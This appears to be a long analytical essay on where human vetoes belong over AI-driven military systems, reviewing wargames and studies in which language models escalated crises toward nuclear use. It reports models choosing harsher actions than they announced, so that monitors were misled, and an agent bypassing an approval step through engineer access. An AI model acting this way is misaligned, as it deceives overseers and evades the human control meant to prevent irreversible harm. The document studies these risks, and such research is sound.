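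Suppose the first six rungs of the ladder are reversible and the seventh is a sinking. If one side needs approval for every step, completing all seven takes 434 seconds. If it needs approval only before the seventh, completing them takes 74 seconds. The boats can then respond quickly to minor moves, but this removes six minutes in which somebody might have telephoned the rival.

The single approval also gives the officer one chance to refuse instead of seven. At the 13.6% catch rate of Anthropic's testers, an officer with seven independent chances would refuse at least once 64% of the time. To match that with one approval, the officer would need a 64% catch rate, but the testers caught only 17% even early in their sessions. If an officer who misses one step would miss them all, however, the other six approvals only add delay. A single approval therefore makes most sense when a reviewer would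 repeat the same error at each step and the one remaining prompt is hard to misread.

The agent must also be unable to bypass the approval step. Amazon required two people to sign off on changes to live systems, where a mistake can do serious damage, but this safeguard failed because the agent had an engineer's access. The permission to take the irreversible step should belong to an account that the agent cannot use.

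A more basic objection is that a series of reversible steps can lead to an irreversible outcome. Suppose an agent deletes a live database in one step and its backups in another. Deleting the live data is reversible while the backups exist, and deleting the backups does no immediate harm while the live data exists. A rule that checks each type of act separately could permit both, and the data would be permanently lost.

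Small doubts about whether each step can be undone also add up. If each supposedly reversible step has an independent 5% chance of being permanent, the chance that ten steps can all be undone is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. For twenty steps, it is about 36%.

Designers can answer part of this objection by checking the overall state of the system instead of each act on its own. Before each step, the software would estimate whether people could still undo everything since the last approval, and how much it would take in total. It would stop for a person once that total passed a limit. In the database example, the second deletion would then need approval, whichever of the two came first. This check is a circuit breaker based on lost reversibility, and its reliability depends on the accuracy of the estimates.

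The estimates are easiest for software with tested backups and few outside effects. They are much harder in the strait, because how hard it is to retreat depends on the rival. Ten boats that have each moved forward a little can turn back unless the rival has closed the channel behind them. Once the rival can see a step and respond to it, the officer no longer controls whether it can be undone, so the last reversible step may come before any step the rival can see.

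## Wargames and simulations with human and machine decision-makers

The students in the cockpit, Anthropic's testers and the programmers who missed hidden defects all worked without an opponent. In a wargame, players act as states or commanders in an imagined conflict, choose their actions and face an opponent's response, while researchers record how far the conflict escalates. No known wargame compares different positions for the human veto, but several show what happens when people, machines or a mix of the two make the decisions.

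### RAND's conflict over the Senkaku Islands

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, reports a game in which every side had AI and autonomous weapons. In the scenario, China had become the dominant power in East Asia, and the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance it. People played the states and chose how much autonomy to give their systems. Wong explained in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that the game was meant to examine whether a conflict can escalate at machine speed if machines make the decisions.

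An article from Japan's Sasakawa Peace Foundation describes the moves in the wargame. After China declared that it would impose its will on the region, the United States launched a cyberattack that cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from China's central AI adviser. The attack had little effect because the carrier was not very modern. Japan and the United States then held exercises around the disputed Senkaku Islands with their ships' missile defences set to fully autonomous, and China only watched. China then sent one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port, as its AI had instructed. The move baffled the American players, and the blockade failed.

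China next turned to unrestricted submarine operations, and an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship was lost. Japan and the United States sent forces to hunt the submarines, and China shot down some of their uncrewed aircraft. The allies responded by sinking a crewed Chinese submarine, which caused the first deaths. China then fired missiles at the allied fleet, which withdrew after taking casualties. When the game ended, the American side said it would have considered attacking China's carriers next.

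RAND concluded that the speed of the autonomous systems had led to inadvertent escalation, and Wong said the machines had escalated "in ways that humans didn't expect and couldn't manage". The submarine campaign is the most likely example of this, because China was using AI and drones to keep civilian ships in port when the violence began. But the Sasakawa Peace Foundation article emphasises two other causes, which slower machines would not have removed. The principles behind the machines' behaviour were unclear, and China may have seen little risk in attacking uncrewed ships and aircraft.

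Humans also took the most consequential step. The allies, who had left most decisions to people, chose to sink the crewed submarine. An approval step would have prevented the sinking only if the approver had disagreed with the people who proposed it.

RAND explains the risk of escalation by who makes the decisions and who is physically present. In its account, escalation is less likely when people decide and machines fight, because people can intervene and the losses are easier to bear. It is much more likely when machines decide and people are in the line of fire. In the game, the allies had roughly the first arrangement and China the second.

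One game cannot separate these two influences, because the sides differed in both. Uncrewed forces may also have added to the escalation. A state has less reason to retaliate when it loses a drone, but its rival also has less reason to hold back from attacking one. In the game, attacks on uncrewed ships and aircraft led to the sinking of a crewed submarine. RAND suggests that crewed systems may deter better than uncrewed ones.

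The allies' caution left China to decide when the conflict escalated. Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues (2020), in *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence*, found a related drawback on a smaller battlefield. They adapted a commercial board game so that small American and Russian ground forces could use robotic combat vehicles. Opponents could easily exploit weaknesses in remotely operated vehicles that crewed and fully autonomous vehicles did not share. The designers had written vulnerability to jamming into the rules, so the result partly reflects their assumptions. The assumption is reasonable for approval designs, though, because if the rival in the strait jams the officer's link, the officer's boats cannot get permission to act.

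### Facing a rival whose AI is unknown

Games like RAND's can illustrate a danger but not test it. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* makes the same criticism of most of the literature on AI and escalation, and reports two tabletop exercises from early 2023 that were meant to do better. The 29 players each had at least ten years of national security experience. They made decisions for a fictional Green State, whose nuclear-armed rival, Purple State, was in a dispute with Green's ally.

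CSIS randomly divided the players into two groups. One group received an estimate of how far Purple had built AI into its national security system, while the other did not know, and everything else was the same. Purple's moves followed a script that escalated regardless of what the players did. The script began with a crisis, moved to a missile strike that killed four of Green's military advisers, and ended with attacks on Green's satellites, warning radars and bomber bases.

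In the first round, each player picked three responses from a menu of 24 that covered diplomacy, information, military force and economic pressure. The two groups' choices did not differ significantly. Over 60% of the players in each group combined several kinds of response, and nobody relied on military options alone. Players who knew nothing about Purple's AI made more diplomatic approaches, hoping to clear up the uncertainty. But CSIS concluded that such gaps in knowledge make escalation more likely once the two states are fighting.

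The first-round result is only weak evidence against runaway escalation. People made every decision, and Purple's AI existed only as a description in a briefing. The rival's moves were scripted, so it could not escalate in response to the players. CSIS writes that the balance of AI capabilities made no difference, but it varied only what players knew about that balance. The groups were also so small, at 14 and 15 people, that a comparison would miss a difference as large as 25% versus 70% at least a fifth of the time.

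The two machines in the strait could escalate a crisis while controlling only their replies to each other's boats, so the danger remains even if CSIS is right that no senior leader is likely to hand every decision to an algorithm. The more useful finding is that experienced people, when they had time, looked for ways to slow the crisis and to reach the human leaders on the other side. The minutes gained from an approval step would have to be used the same way.

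### Eight nations run by one model

Later studies removed the human decision-makers. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) put large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, in charge of eight fictional nations. One model played all eight nations in each run, and no person could veto its actions. On each of 14 simulated days, every nation could send messages and take up to three other actions from a menu ranging from peace talks to a nuclear attack. Another model then summarised the consequences.

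The study varied the model and the opening situation, which was either neutral, an invasion or a cyberattack, and ran each combination ten times. To measure escalation, it gave each act a score:

| Kind of act | Score |
|---|---|
| De-escalation | −2 |
| Keeping the status quo | 0 |
| Posturing | 4 |
| Non-violent escalation | 12 |
| Violent escalation | 28 |
| Nuclear escalation | 60 |

All five models escalated at the start, and none de-escalated significantly over the two weeks. GPT-3.5 had the steepest average rise, from 10.15 to 26.02 points per nation in the neutral situation. The other models' scores also usually ended higher than they began, but most of those increases were not statistically significant. In some runs the score jumped by more than 50% in a day, and Rivera and colleagues found no pattern that predicted the jumps.

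Nuclear attacks were rare except with GPT-4-Base. In the neutral situation, GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never ordered one, and nuclear attacks made up about 0.2% of the actions of GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat. They made up about 7% of the actions of GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the training that teaches a model to follow instructions and avoid harm.

The score can be misleading because it adds up acts. In the neutral situation, GPT-4 averaged 9.78 with no violent acts, while Llama-2-Chat averaged 4.44 although it sometimes attacked and occasionally used nuclear weapons. GPT-4 took roughly three times as many actions, so its small provocations added up to a higher score than Llama-2-Chat's more serious acts. A person with a veto would probably worry more about Llama-2-Chat.

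These models date from 2023 or earlier, and their scores are now mainly of historical interest. The design has lasted longer. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, reused the neutral situation to test whether simple changes could reduce escalation. They used one small model, Mistral-7B, and ran each version ten times:

| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
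|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1.0) | 6.37 | – |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Prompt to weigh goals against unwanted reactions | 4.61 | 28% |
| Prompt to think about de-escalation | 2.76 | 57% |

Temperature is a setting that controls how random a model's output is. Adding a short summary of research on escalation helped much less, cutting the score by only 8%. Nuclear actions disappeared with the de-escalation prompt, but the ten original runs had included only about six, which could have come from just one or two runs.

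Elbaum and Panter chose a small model with little safety training as a hard test, because they expected it to escalate more readily than the earlier models. It did not clearly do so, since its starting average was below those of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, if the scores are comparable. They also did not measure whether the nations achieved their goals, so the versions that escalated less may have given up more.

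The study shows that people can change a machine's behaviour before an exchange begins, without slowing the exchange. But even the versions that escalated least still escalated. An instruction in a prompt reduces the number of harmful proposals a reviewer has to catch, but it doesn't block the ones the machine still makes. Research on reliable aids suggests that if those proposals are rarer, the reviewer may also be less ready for them.

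### Three models in a nuclear crisis

For *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three newer models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of two nuclear-armed states. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for 21 games and 329 turns in total. Again, nobody could veto a move.

On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next action, announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides chose at the same time. The 30 options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The models saw written descriptions of the options, while Payne recorded their level on a numerical scale that ended at 1,000.

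In 20 of the 21 games, at least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons. In 76%, the conflict reached threats of a strategic nuclear attack on the opponent's homeland. All-out strategic war occurred three times, but a model deliberately chose it only once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 picked a lower option and the game's accident rule raised it to the maximum. Under this rule, a chosen act was occasionally replaced with a harsher one, and only the side that had made the choice was informed. Such accidents happened in 86% of games.

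The models could reduce their level of violence, but none chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. Threats seldom made an opponent back down. Opponents de-escalated 25% of the time after nuclear-level acts, including signals, and 18% of the time after actual tactical nuclear use.

Escalation differed greatly depending on which models were paired. In a scenario about the credibility of an alliance, two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. In the same scenario, Claude and Gemini reached strategic nuclear threats, and their game ended in 16 turns. A model's behaviour against one opponent may therefore be a poor guide to how it would behave against another.

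League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, got a calmer result from a game between two nuclear-armed states with a border dispute. The AI players made nuclear demonstrations but avoided war for several turns. League and Dawson had expected worse from earlier studies, and they raised the stakes, partly by giving one side new tactical nuclear weapons. They think nobody yet knows whether the escalation in such games comes from the models or from something else.

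Rivera and colleagues suspect that models escalate because of their training data, since scholars of international relations have written more about how states escalate than about how they step back. The wording of the task also matters, as Elbaum and Panter more than halved their model's score by changing fewer than fifty words. In Payne's games, the scenarios with a deadline also had different plots from those without one, so the deadline's effect is hard to isolate. The figure of 20 games in 21 therefore applies only to these models in these scenarios and does not estimate the probability that an AI adviser would recommend nuclear use in a real crisis.

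### What a reviewer would have to refuse

Games without people can show what a person with a veto might be asked to approve. Payne counted the reactions to 268 nuclear-level acts, about two-fifths of all the models' choices. If each side had needed human approval for such acts, its reviewer would have received six or seven requests per game. Approval fatigue would be less of a problem than it was for Anthropic's testers, some of whom saw more than fifty prompts, and the requests would have been much easier to notice than a line of code.

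Some proposals would still have been easy to misjudge. In one game, GPT-5.2 held back for 18 turns and then, with defeat close, chose an expanded nuclear campaign that it described as "controlled" and "strictly limited to military targets". A reviewer who had approved 18 fairly restrained proposals would have had to refuse the nineteenth despite this description. If the reviewer had approved it, the accident rule would then have turned it into all-out war, because approval covers the choice of an act and not errors in carrying it out.

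A monitor who followed only the public messages between the two sides would also have thought the crisis milder than it was. At low levels of escalation, Claude did what it had announced 84% of the time, but in the middle range, which included the first use of nuclear weapons, 70% of its actions were harsher than announced.

The lack of concessions points to a general weakness of approval designs. A reviewer who can only accept or refuse the software's proposals can keep the exchange from escalating, but cannot offer the rival anything in return for stopping unless the software proposes it. The officer in the strait needs a third option for ordering a different action, or at least a telephone line.

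A commander who refuses to escalate can also appear to be losing. GPT-5.2 mostly held back in its four open-ended games against the other models, and it lost all four as its opponents exploited its restraint. A commander who kept refusing nuclear proposals would have been in a similar position, with ministers asking why the enemy was gaining ground. These defeats depended partly on how the game awarded victory, and a real state might willingly give up territory to avoid a nuclear war. But they suggest why a person who judges the danger correctly might still approve a nuclear proposal.

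### Where experts put the veto

Testing whether people would refuse requires human players. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared 214 national security experts, who played in 48 teams, with teams simulated by GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The experts and the models played the same game separately, advising the US president in a crisis near Taiwan, where many small Chinese militia vessels had come close to an American carrier group.

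In the first move, the teams set the rules for opening fire, and so decided where humans would have a veto. They could, for example, order ships to hold fire unless the president approved. They could also let a new AI weapon fire automatically, use it only to find targets, or leave it off. The researchers varied the weapon's accuracy and the crew's training, but neither detectably affected the experts' choices.

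In the second move, the president used the weapon regardless of the advice, and it misfired and killed Chinese militia members. Some teams then had to respond to a China that wanted to escalate, and others to a China that wanted to maintain the status quo. China's aim affected the teams' choices, unlike the weapon's accuracy.

Lamparth and colleagues classified the actions as aggressive or de-escalatory and compared the two moves:

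| Players | Aggressive in move two after an aggressive move one | Aggressive in move two after a de-escalatory move one |
|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 94% | 65% |
| GPT-3.5 | 98% | 85% |
| GPT-4 | 99% | 73% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 86% |

The experts were somewhat more likely than the models to stay calm if they had started calmly, but they still turned aggressive about two-thirds of the time after an accident in which their own side had done the killing. With only 48 teams, the true figure could be from 50% to 78%, so the gap between the experts and GPT-4 may not be real. Rivera and colleagues, by contrast, point to earlier wargames in which people tended to be more cautious than their models. Either way, a human veto does not guarantee restraint, because the person holding it may also choose to escalate.

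The models sometimes recommended a weaker human veto. When the president's briefing listed the priorities of protecting American lives, limiting damage to the ships and avoiding escalation, GPT-4 became less likely to recommend holding fire unless the president approved, and GPT-3.5 became more likely to fire at Chinese vessels. Avoiding escalation was the lowest priority, so the models may have been following the other two.

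Lamparth and colleagues give good reasons not to substitute models for human reviewers, even though models are cheap and never tire. The simulated advisers rarely disagreed with one another, even when the researchers told the models that the advisers had to discuss their differences. Describing every adviser as a strict pacifist or as an aggressive sociopath made no significant difference to the team's decisions. A simulated reviewer might therefore agree with almost anything, and its catch rate could not be used to estimate a person's. Newer models may do better, but researchers would need to compare them with people before using them as substitutes.

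Joshua Keating took part in a similar game at Stanford's Hoover Institution and described it in *How AI could make wars go nuclear* (2026). Congressional staff and China specialists played Chinese leaders who had to decide whether to switch on an AI system to defend their fleet. The system had been 95% accurate in tests. Every group chose the setting that required a human order before firing, and kept it no matter how dangerous the crisis became. In the script, the system then malfunctioned and killed American troops anyway.

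Participants in Keating's game strongly preferred to require human approval, but they were in a conference room and would not lose a ship by waiting. RAND's players, who faced an active opponent, set their missile defences to full autonomy. Neither game shows what approval achieves. In Keating's game, the script bypassed the veto, so the groups never had a chance to refuse the fatal shot.

George Mason University's *Artificial Instinct* (2024) compared an AI security council with human decision-makers in another Taiwan crisis. The AI sometimes recommended responses that the humans would have adopted had they thought of them, but it also ignored some questions. The university saw this as a serious problem for real use without regular human intervention. The finding supports human review but doesn't show how often reviewers would reject a bad recommendation. No published game appears to give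 people a veto over a live model's proposals and count how often they use it.

### A turn is not a unit of time

The main studies differ in who decided and what the researchers changed, but none of them changed the position of the veto:

| Study | Who chose the acts | Who could veto them | What varied | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND | People, some following AI advice | Players, who set each system's autonomy | Nothing, as there was one game | Moves |
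| CSIS | People, against a script | The same people | Knowledge of the rival's AI | Three rounds |
| Rivera and colleagues | Models | Nobody | Model and opening situation | 14 simulated days |
| Elbaum and Panter | One model | Nobody | Temperature and prompt | 14 simulated days |
| *AI Arms and Influence* | Models | Nobody | Model, scenario and deadline | Up to 40 turns |
| Lamparth and colleagues | Expert teams or models | A scripted president | Weapon, crew and China's attitude | Two moves |

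The last column is as much of an obstacle as the third. In a turn-based game, the other side waits until everyone has decided, so an officer who takes an hour to approve an act reaches the same rung on the same turn as one who takes a second. Approval and monitoring would therefore produce the same escalation speed unless the reviewer refused something, and delay, which is the main thing slowing escalation in the ladder model, would have no effect.

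Payne's deadlines do not solve this problem, because they limited only the number of turns left before the game ended, and a model could still finish its reasoning on every turn. The officer in the strait faces a rival who acts while the reasoning is still under way. Rivera and colleagues likewise assumed that every act took effect immediately, although real orders take time to carry out and people can sometimes recall them in the meantime. RAND's game was about machine speed, but its players could only think at human speed, so the game had to represent the difference without having them experience it.

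An article in War on the Rocks, a website on defence and strategy, argues that wargames fundamentally produce data about people. The games reveal players' professional habits and appetite for risk, which they might never mention in an interview. On this view, putting models in every seat yields information about the models but little about war. This is a strong objection to using models to predict how leaders would behave. It matters less if armed forces plan to use such models, since people would then also need to know how the models behave.

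### The missing experiment

An experiment that isolates the position of the veto would keep the software, the rival and the information on the screen the same, and change only when a person can intervene. It would have to run continuously, with both sides' boats moving while the person thinks. Four versions would be enough:

| Version | When the machine's act starts | What the person can do |
|---|---|---|
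| Audit | At once | Read the log and change the rules before the next episode |
| Monitoring | At once | Press stop at any time |
| Approval | When the person agrees | Refuse any act |
| Timer | After a delay copied from the approval version | Nothing |

The timer is probably the most informative of these. If approval and the timer led to the same escalation, people would be helping only by adding delay. If approval led to less escalation, the difference would be due to their judgement. Comparing the timer with the first audit episode would show the effect of delay alone, and comparing monitoring with that episode would show whether anyone presses stop in time. The later audit episodes would show how much people learn from the log.

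In the main experiment, the rival should be software so that everyone faces the same opponent. In half the episodes it would wait for a reply before acting, and in the other half it would act every two seconds regardless. The officer's software should also have a fast and a slow version. The ladder model predicts that approval slows the exchange most when the machines are fast and the rival waits, and that a stop button comes too late when both machines are fast.

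Some episodes should begin with a false report that the participant could expose by checking a separate source, and others with a real attack. Without real attacks, a participant who refused everything would get a perfect score. Most episodes should contain no crisis, because a participant who expects trouble every few minutes will be more alert than an officer at the end of a quiet night. Participants should do this kind of work professionally and should not know which episodes matter.

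The main results would be the number of rungs climbed per minute, the highest rung reached, and how much of the damage people could undo. Researchers should fix the escalation ladder in advance and report the number of acts separately from their severity, to avoid the problem with GPT-4 and Llama-2-Chat. They should also count refusals of harmful proposals, refusals of sound ones, and boats lost to real attacks during a delay.

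Using a software rival also lets researchers save the state of the game just before each decision. They can later restart from that point many times with the opposite decision to see whether a refusal ended the exchange or only postponed the next step.

The experiment would need more people than any of these games had. Suppose half of the episodes reach an irreversible act under monitoring and 30% do under approval. Researchers would need about 93 independent participants in each version to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual threshold for significance. The timer version needs no participants, so the other three would take about 280 people. If approval lowered the rate only to 40%, each version would need about 390. Letting each person play several episodes would help, but less than adding people, because someone who misses one harmful proposal may well miss the next.

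Cost is a more likely obstacle to testing human vetoes in these games than technology. *The Role of Automated War Gaming in Strategic Analysis* (Bennett and Davis, 1984) already described a RAND system in which any or all of the players could be automated. The code for Rivera and colleagues' simulation and for Payne's tournament is public, so a researcher could begin by letting a person review one side's chosen actions and refuse them before they take effect. This would measure refusals against a responsive opponent for the first time, but it would not show the effect of delay because the games proceed in turns.

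Volunteers in a laboratory know that a wrong decision won't start a war, so the catch rates would remain uncertain. The differences between the four versions should be more reliable, because all four would have the same artificial stakes. A later round could replace the rival's software with people and tell only half of them where the officer's veto lies. If those who know attack sooner than the rest, or hold back more, the position of the veto affects the exchange even before anyone uses it.

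## When giving up the veto is itself a threat

The argument that approval slows escalation assumes that the rival does not try to exploit the officer's veto. A rival that knows a person can still stop the other side's boats may push harder, hoping to frighten the officer into backing down. It may also give up its own veto and announce that its boats can no longer turn back, as players in RAND's Senkaku game did on a small scale when they used autonomy settings to signal resolve.

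### Chicken with a machine at the wheel

In a game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window can no longer swerve. If the other driver sees this, they have to swerve or crash. Political scientists call this tying one's hands. The economist Thomas Schelling used the same idea to explain nuclear brinkmanship, in which a leader who would be mad to start a nuclear war can still gain by raising the risk of one.

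Suppose each side in the strait must either hold its line or withdraw. A side that holds while the other withdraws gains 1, and the side that withdraws loses 1. If both hold, the clash costs each of them 10, and if both withdraw, neither gains or loses. A side that expects its rival to hold with probability p can then compare:

- holding: (1 − p) − 10p
- withdrawing: −p

The rival does better by holding only if p is below 10%. If a state hands its boats to software that has no stop button, and the rival knows it, p rises towards 100% and the rival does best to withdraw. Even a rise from 5% to 15% in the rival's estimate of p would be enough to make it withdraw. But the threshold depends on the stakes. If the rival lost 9 instead of 1 by withdrawing, it would hold until p reached 50%.

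The committed side gains this advantage by giving up its ability to correct a mistake. The rival may not have heard the announcement, may not believe it, or may have made the same commitment an hour earlier. With these payoffs, committing is better than a mutual withdrawal only if the rival withdraws more than about 91% of the time. A false alarm could also start the clash when nobody has crossed the line. If the machine has a 1% chance each month of firing by mistake, the chance of at least one mistake is about 11% over a year and 45% over five years.

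### Dead Hand kept an officer

Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, apply this reasoning to nuclear launch. Leaders have other ways to make a nuclear threat more believable, such as putting missiles on hair-trigger alert or staking their reputation on a public promise. But a person must still choose to launch, and an opponent may doubt that anyone would. A computer with launch authority would launch whenever its trigger conditions were met, even if doing so were suicidal.

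The best-known real system did not go that far. The Soviet Union built Dead Hand, also called Perimeter, during the Cold War, and some form of it may still be active. Once switched on, it worked in three stages:

1. A network of radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors looked for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory.
2. If the sensors detected one, the system checked whether it still had a communications link to the Soviet leadership.
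3. If the link was dead, the system treated the leaders as dead too and passed launch authority to a lower-level official in a protected bunker.

Dead Hand was an approval design, since no missile would launch unless the official agreed. Like Petrov, the official could have doubted the machine, but might have been in a bunker with only the sensor readings and the loss of contact with Moscow to judge by.

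Passing authority down the chain of command can also strengthen a threat. A junior officer may be less deterred by the prospect of retaliation than a head of state, and might launch without good reason. The Soviet Union, however, built Dead Hand for defense, to guarantee retaliation if an American first strike killed the leadership. It gave Moscow no obvious help in seizing territory.

### A Russian threat over Estonia

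Schwartz and Horowitz wanted to know whether automation would make an aggressive threat more effective. Their scenario is set in 2030, after Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member. Vladimir Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in the UK and other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces in Estonia.

In one version, Putin keeps control of the launch. In the other, an AI system launches automatically if Russia's early-warning systems detect a NATO missile launch or the deployment of strike aircraft. In both versions, British and American intelligence agencies have confirmed the order. Respondents estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed this red line, and rated their support for Britain helping to cross it.

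| Study | Who took part | Perceived chance of nuclear use, automated threat | Support for crossing the red line | Perceived risk of an accidental launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, September 2023 | 800 members of the UK public | 12.3 percentage points higher | Lower | Over 13 points higher |
| Second, February 2024 | About 1,060 members of the UK public | Higher | Lower, but not statistically significant | Higher |
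| Third, October 2024 | 117 UK Members of Parliament | No significant difference (about 39% for both threats) | About 9 points lower | No significant difference |

In the first study, 20% of people who read about the automated threat strongly opposed crossing the red line, compared with 10.9% of those who read about the threat under Putin's control. Overall support for crossing it was still between 42% and 47%. Schwartz and Horowitz attribute this support to NATO's promise to defend its members and to a suspicion that Russia was bluffing. In the game of chicken, many respondents may have thought that abandoning an ally would be nearly as bad as a clash.

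The automated version in the first study also stated that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. This wording is strong, because a real system might include an override. The second study was a harder test because it removed that sentence and the matching one about Putin. The automated threat was still more believable, but its effect on willingness to back down was no longer clear.

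The MPs were too few to divide into groups, so each read both versions in random order. Their nine-point shift amounts to about ten people. The shift is puzzling because, in theory, a target backs down after coming to believe the threat, yet the MPs backed down more often from the automated threat without finding it more credible. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have been less sure of their estimate for the automated threat, since nobody can bargain with a computer, and preferred to avoid the worst case. Or the MPs may have felt that they could more easily explain a retreat to voters by citing an unprecedented machine. The study tested neither explanation.

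Schwartz and Horowitz call the evidence "somewhat inconsistent", which is fair because only the first study supports both steps of the theory: that automation makes a threat more believable, and that a more believable threat makes retreat more likely. That study also found no significant increase in how threatening Russia seemed or in support for military spending, although Schwartz and Horowitz had expected both as drawbacks for the side making the threat. But any nuclear threat had already pushed these answers close to their limits, leaving little room for a further rise.

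They also suggest that fear of an accident could help the side making the threat. But the survey question was about a mistaken launch even if NATO stayed behind the red line. Staying behind the line would offer little protection against such a launch, so NATO would have more reason to get the machine switched off than to comply with the threat.

The survey respondents also did not have to make a real choice between abandoning Estonia and risking London, and they read in a paragraph intelligence that a cabinet would argue over for hours. The studies cover a single moment in one crisis between one pair of opponents, so they measure the first reaction to a threat but not how far an exchange would escalate afterwards.

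### Proving that the wheel is gone

The scenario also told respondents that the machine was switched on, which removed the hardest part of making such a threat. A rival can't see whether a launch program has an override the way a driver in a game of chicken can see the other driver throw out the steering wheel. In their August essay *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) point out that a state is unlikely to share its source code, since an enemy might find a weakness in it. If automated threats work, a state also has good reason to claim to have a system it doesn't, or to secretly keep a way to stop the one it has.

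Rivals would have to judge such a claim by other signs. It is more plausible from a leader who is losing a war or distrusts the army, and intercepted messages might support or refute it. Schwartz and Horowitz think even a modest probability could make a target hesitate. They call the 9 to 13 point shifts they found meaningful but modest, since many respondents did not change their minds.

### The case that the slower side loses

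A state might drop its veto just to keep up with a rival, without wanting to threaten anyone. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, argues that AI can gather and sort information almost instantly, but the whole cycle runs at human speed as long as a person makes the decision. The article says that a rival willing to remove the person would be faster by orders of magnitude, and that insisting on full human control against such a rival "guarantees we lose before we can control anything".

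Its best evidence comes from computer security. The Zero Day Clock, an industry tracker, measures the average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and the first observed attack exploiting it. The average fell below a year around 2021, below a month in 2025, and below a week and then a day in 2026. If a defender's software writes a patch immediately but a human reviewer takes two days to approve it, the attackers have at least a day's head start.

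Weapons offer some evidence too. Just Security describes the V2U, a drone Russia deployed in February 2025, which Ukrainian intelligence called autonomous. It can reportedly select and attack targets without an operator, even where jamming blocks radio control. Jamming may have been a stronger reason than speed to remove the operator, since an operator who cannot reach a drone cannot veto its attacks.

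The Cipher Brief's article also objects that many vetoes are nominal. Under a Microsoft programme that ProPublica reported in 2025, engineers in China maintained US government cloud systems while American "digital escorts" entered the changes for them, often without understanding the code. The article describes this kind of review as the worst of both options because it slows the work without making it safer.

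That argument holds for a race, but in an escalating exchange neither side wins by reaching the top of the ladder first. In the ladder model, even an officer who approved everything slowed the climb by a factor of 31. Patching is a race, because whoever gets to the flaw first has the advantage. It also provokes nobody, so a defender could drop human approval for patches without speeding up escalation. The strongest evidence for acting quickly therefore concerns an act that hardly needs this kind of veto. The argument is more worrying where a fast attack could leave the slower side unable to respond.

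### Keeping a veto under pressure

Retaliatory forces that can survive a first strike remove much of that worry. Suppose a surprise attack would destroy 95% of a state's 200 nuclear warheads. Only ten would survive, so its leaders would feel pressure to launch on the first warning. If 100 were on submarines that the attacker couldn't find, 105 would survive, and the leaders could wait a day to learn what had happened. Schwartz and Horowitz call stronger retaliatory forces the surest way for a nuclear-armed state to avoid being trapped by automated threats. But these forces don't solve the problem completely, since British MPs became less willing to defend Estonia even though Britain has nuclear weapons.

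The same reasoning applies to the boats in the strait. A navy that would lose its only fleet in two minutes has to respond within two minutes, but one with ships in other ports can give its officer time to think, at the risk of losing some boats.

States can also limit the delay to steps that escalate the conflict. The Cipher Brief's article stresses speed but also rejects full autonomy, and it calls for rules that distinguish reversible actions from irreversible ones. Software could dodge a ramming or shoot down an incoming missile at once, but wait for the officer's approval before attacking the ship that launched it. This fails when the best defence is an attack. If the ship is about to fire again, people may die during a minute's delay, and the officer will want the veto removed when it matters most.

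A more surprising reply is that automated retaliation could make leaders less hasty. Suppose a warning has probability p of being real. Launching in error costs M, and failing to retaliate against a real attack costs L. A leader who weighs only these two costs launches if:

p > M/(M + L)

If M is 100 and L is 25, the leader launches once the warning seems more than 80% likely to be real. If a system like Dead Hand makes retaliation nearly certain anyway, the leader loses much less by waiting. If L drops to 1, the threshold rises to 99%.

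This works only if the system waits for an actual attack. Dead Hand needed an explosion, a broken communications link and an official willing to launch. The machine in the Estonia scenario would launch on a warning about aircraft, so a sensor error would trigger a nuclear attack before anyone had time to question the warning. Schwartz and Horowitz list other dangers, including hacking and the lack of real data on nuclear war for training a learning system. Few scholars favour automating nuclear use, although Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin have argued that the United States needs its own Dead Hand.

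### What American rules require

Current US policy does not settle whether a person must hold a veto over each use of force. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* says that the Pentagon's directive DoDD 3000.09 does not prohibit autonomous weapons. The directive requires "appropriate" human judgment, a deliberately flexible standard that calls for broad human involvement in how, when, where and why a weapon is used, but not manual control of the weapon.

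The directive has two exceptions that matter for the argument about speed. It doesn't cover cyber capabilities, where the pressure to act fast is greatest. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior review of a new weapon in cases of "urgent military need", when a rival's speed would be most alarming. Congress must now be told of any waiver.

Some vetoes also exist only as rules. Just Security notes that certain weapons can operate fully autonomously and that only doctrine and policy keep them semi-autonomous. A commander could remove such a veto with an order, and a rival might not find out until the weapons fired.

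The White House memorandum of 5 June 2026 seems to favour monitoring over approval. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed", which doesn't require anyone's agreement beforehand. It also directs agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system the military depends on, which rules out a supplier veto.

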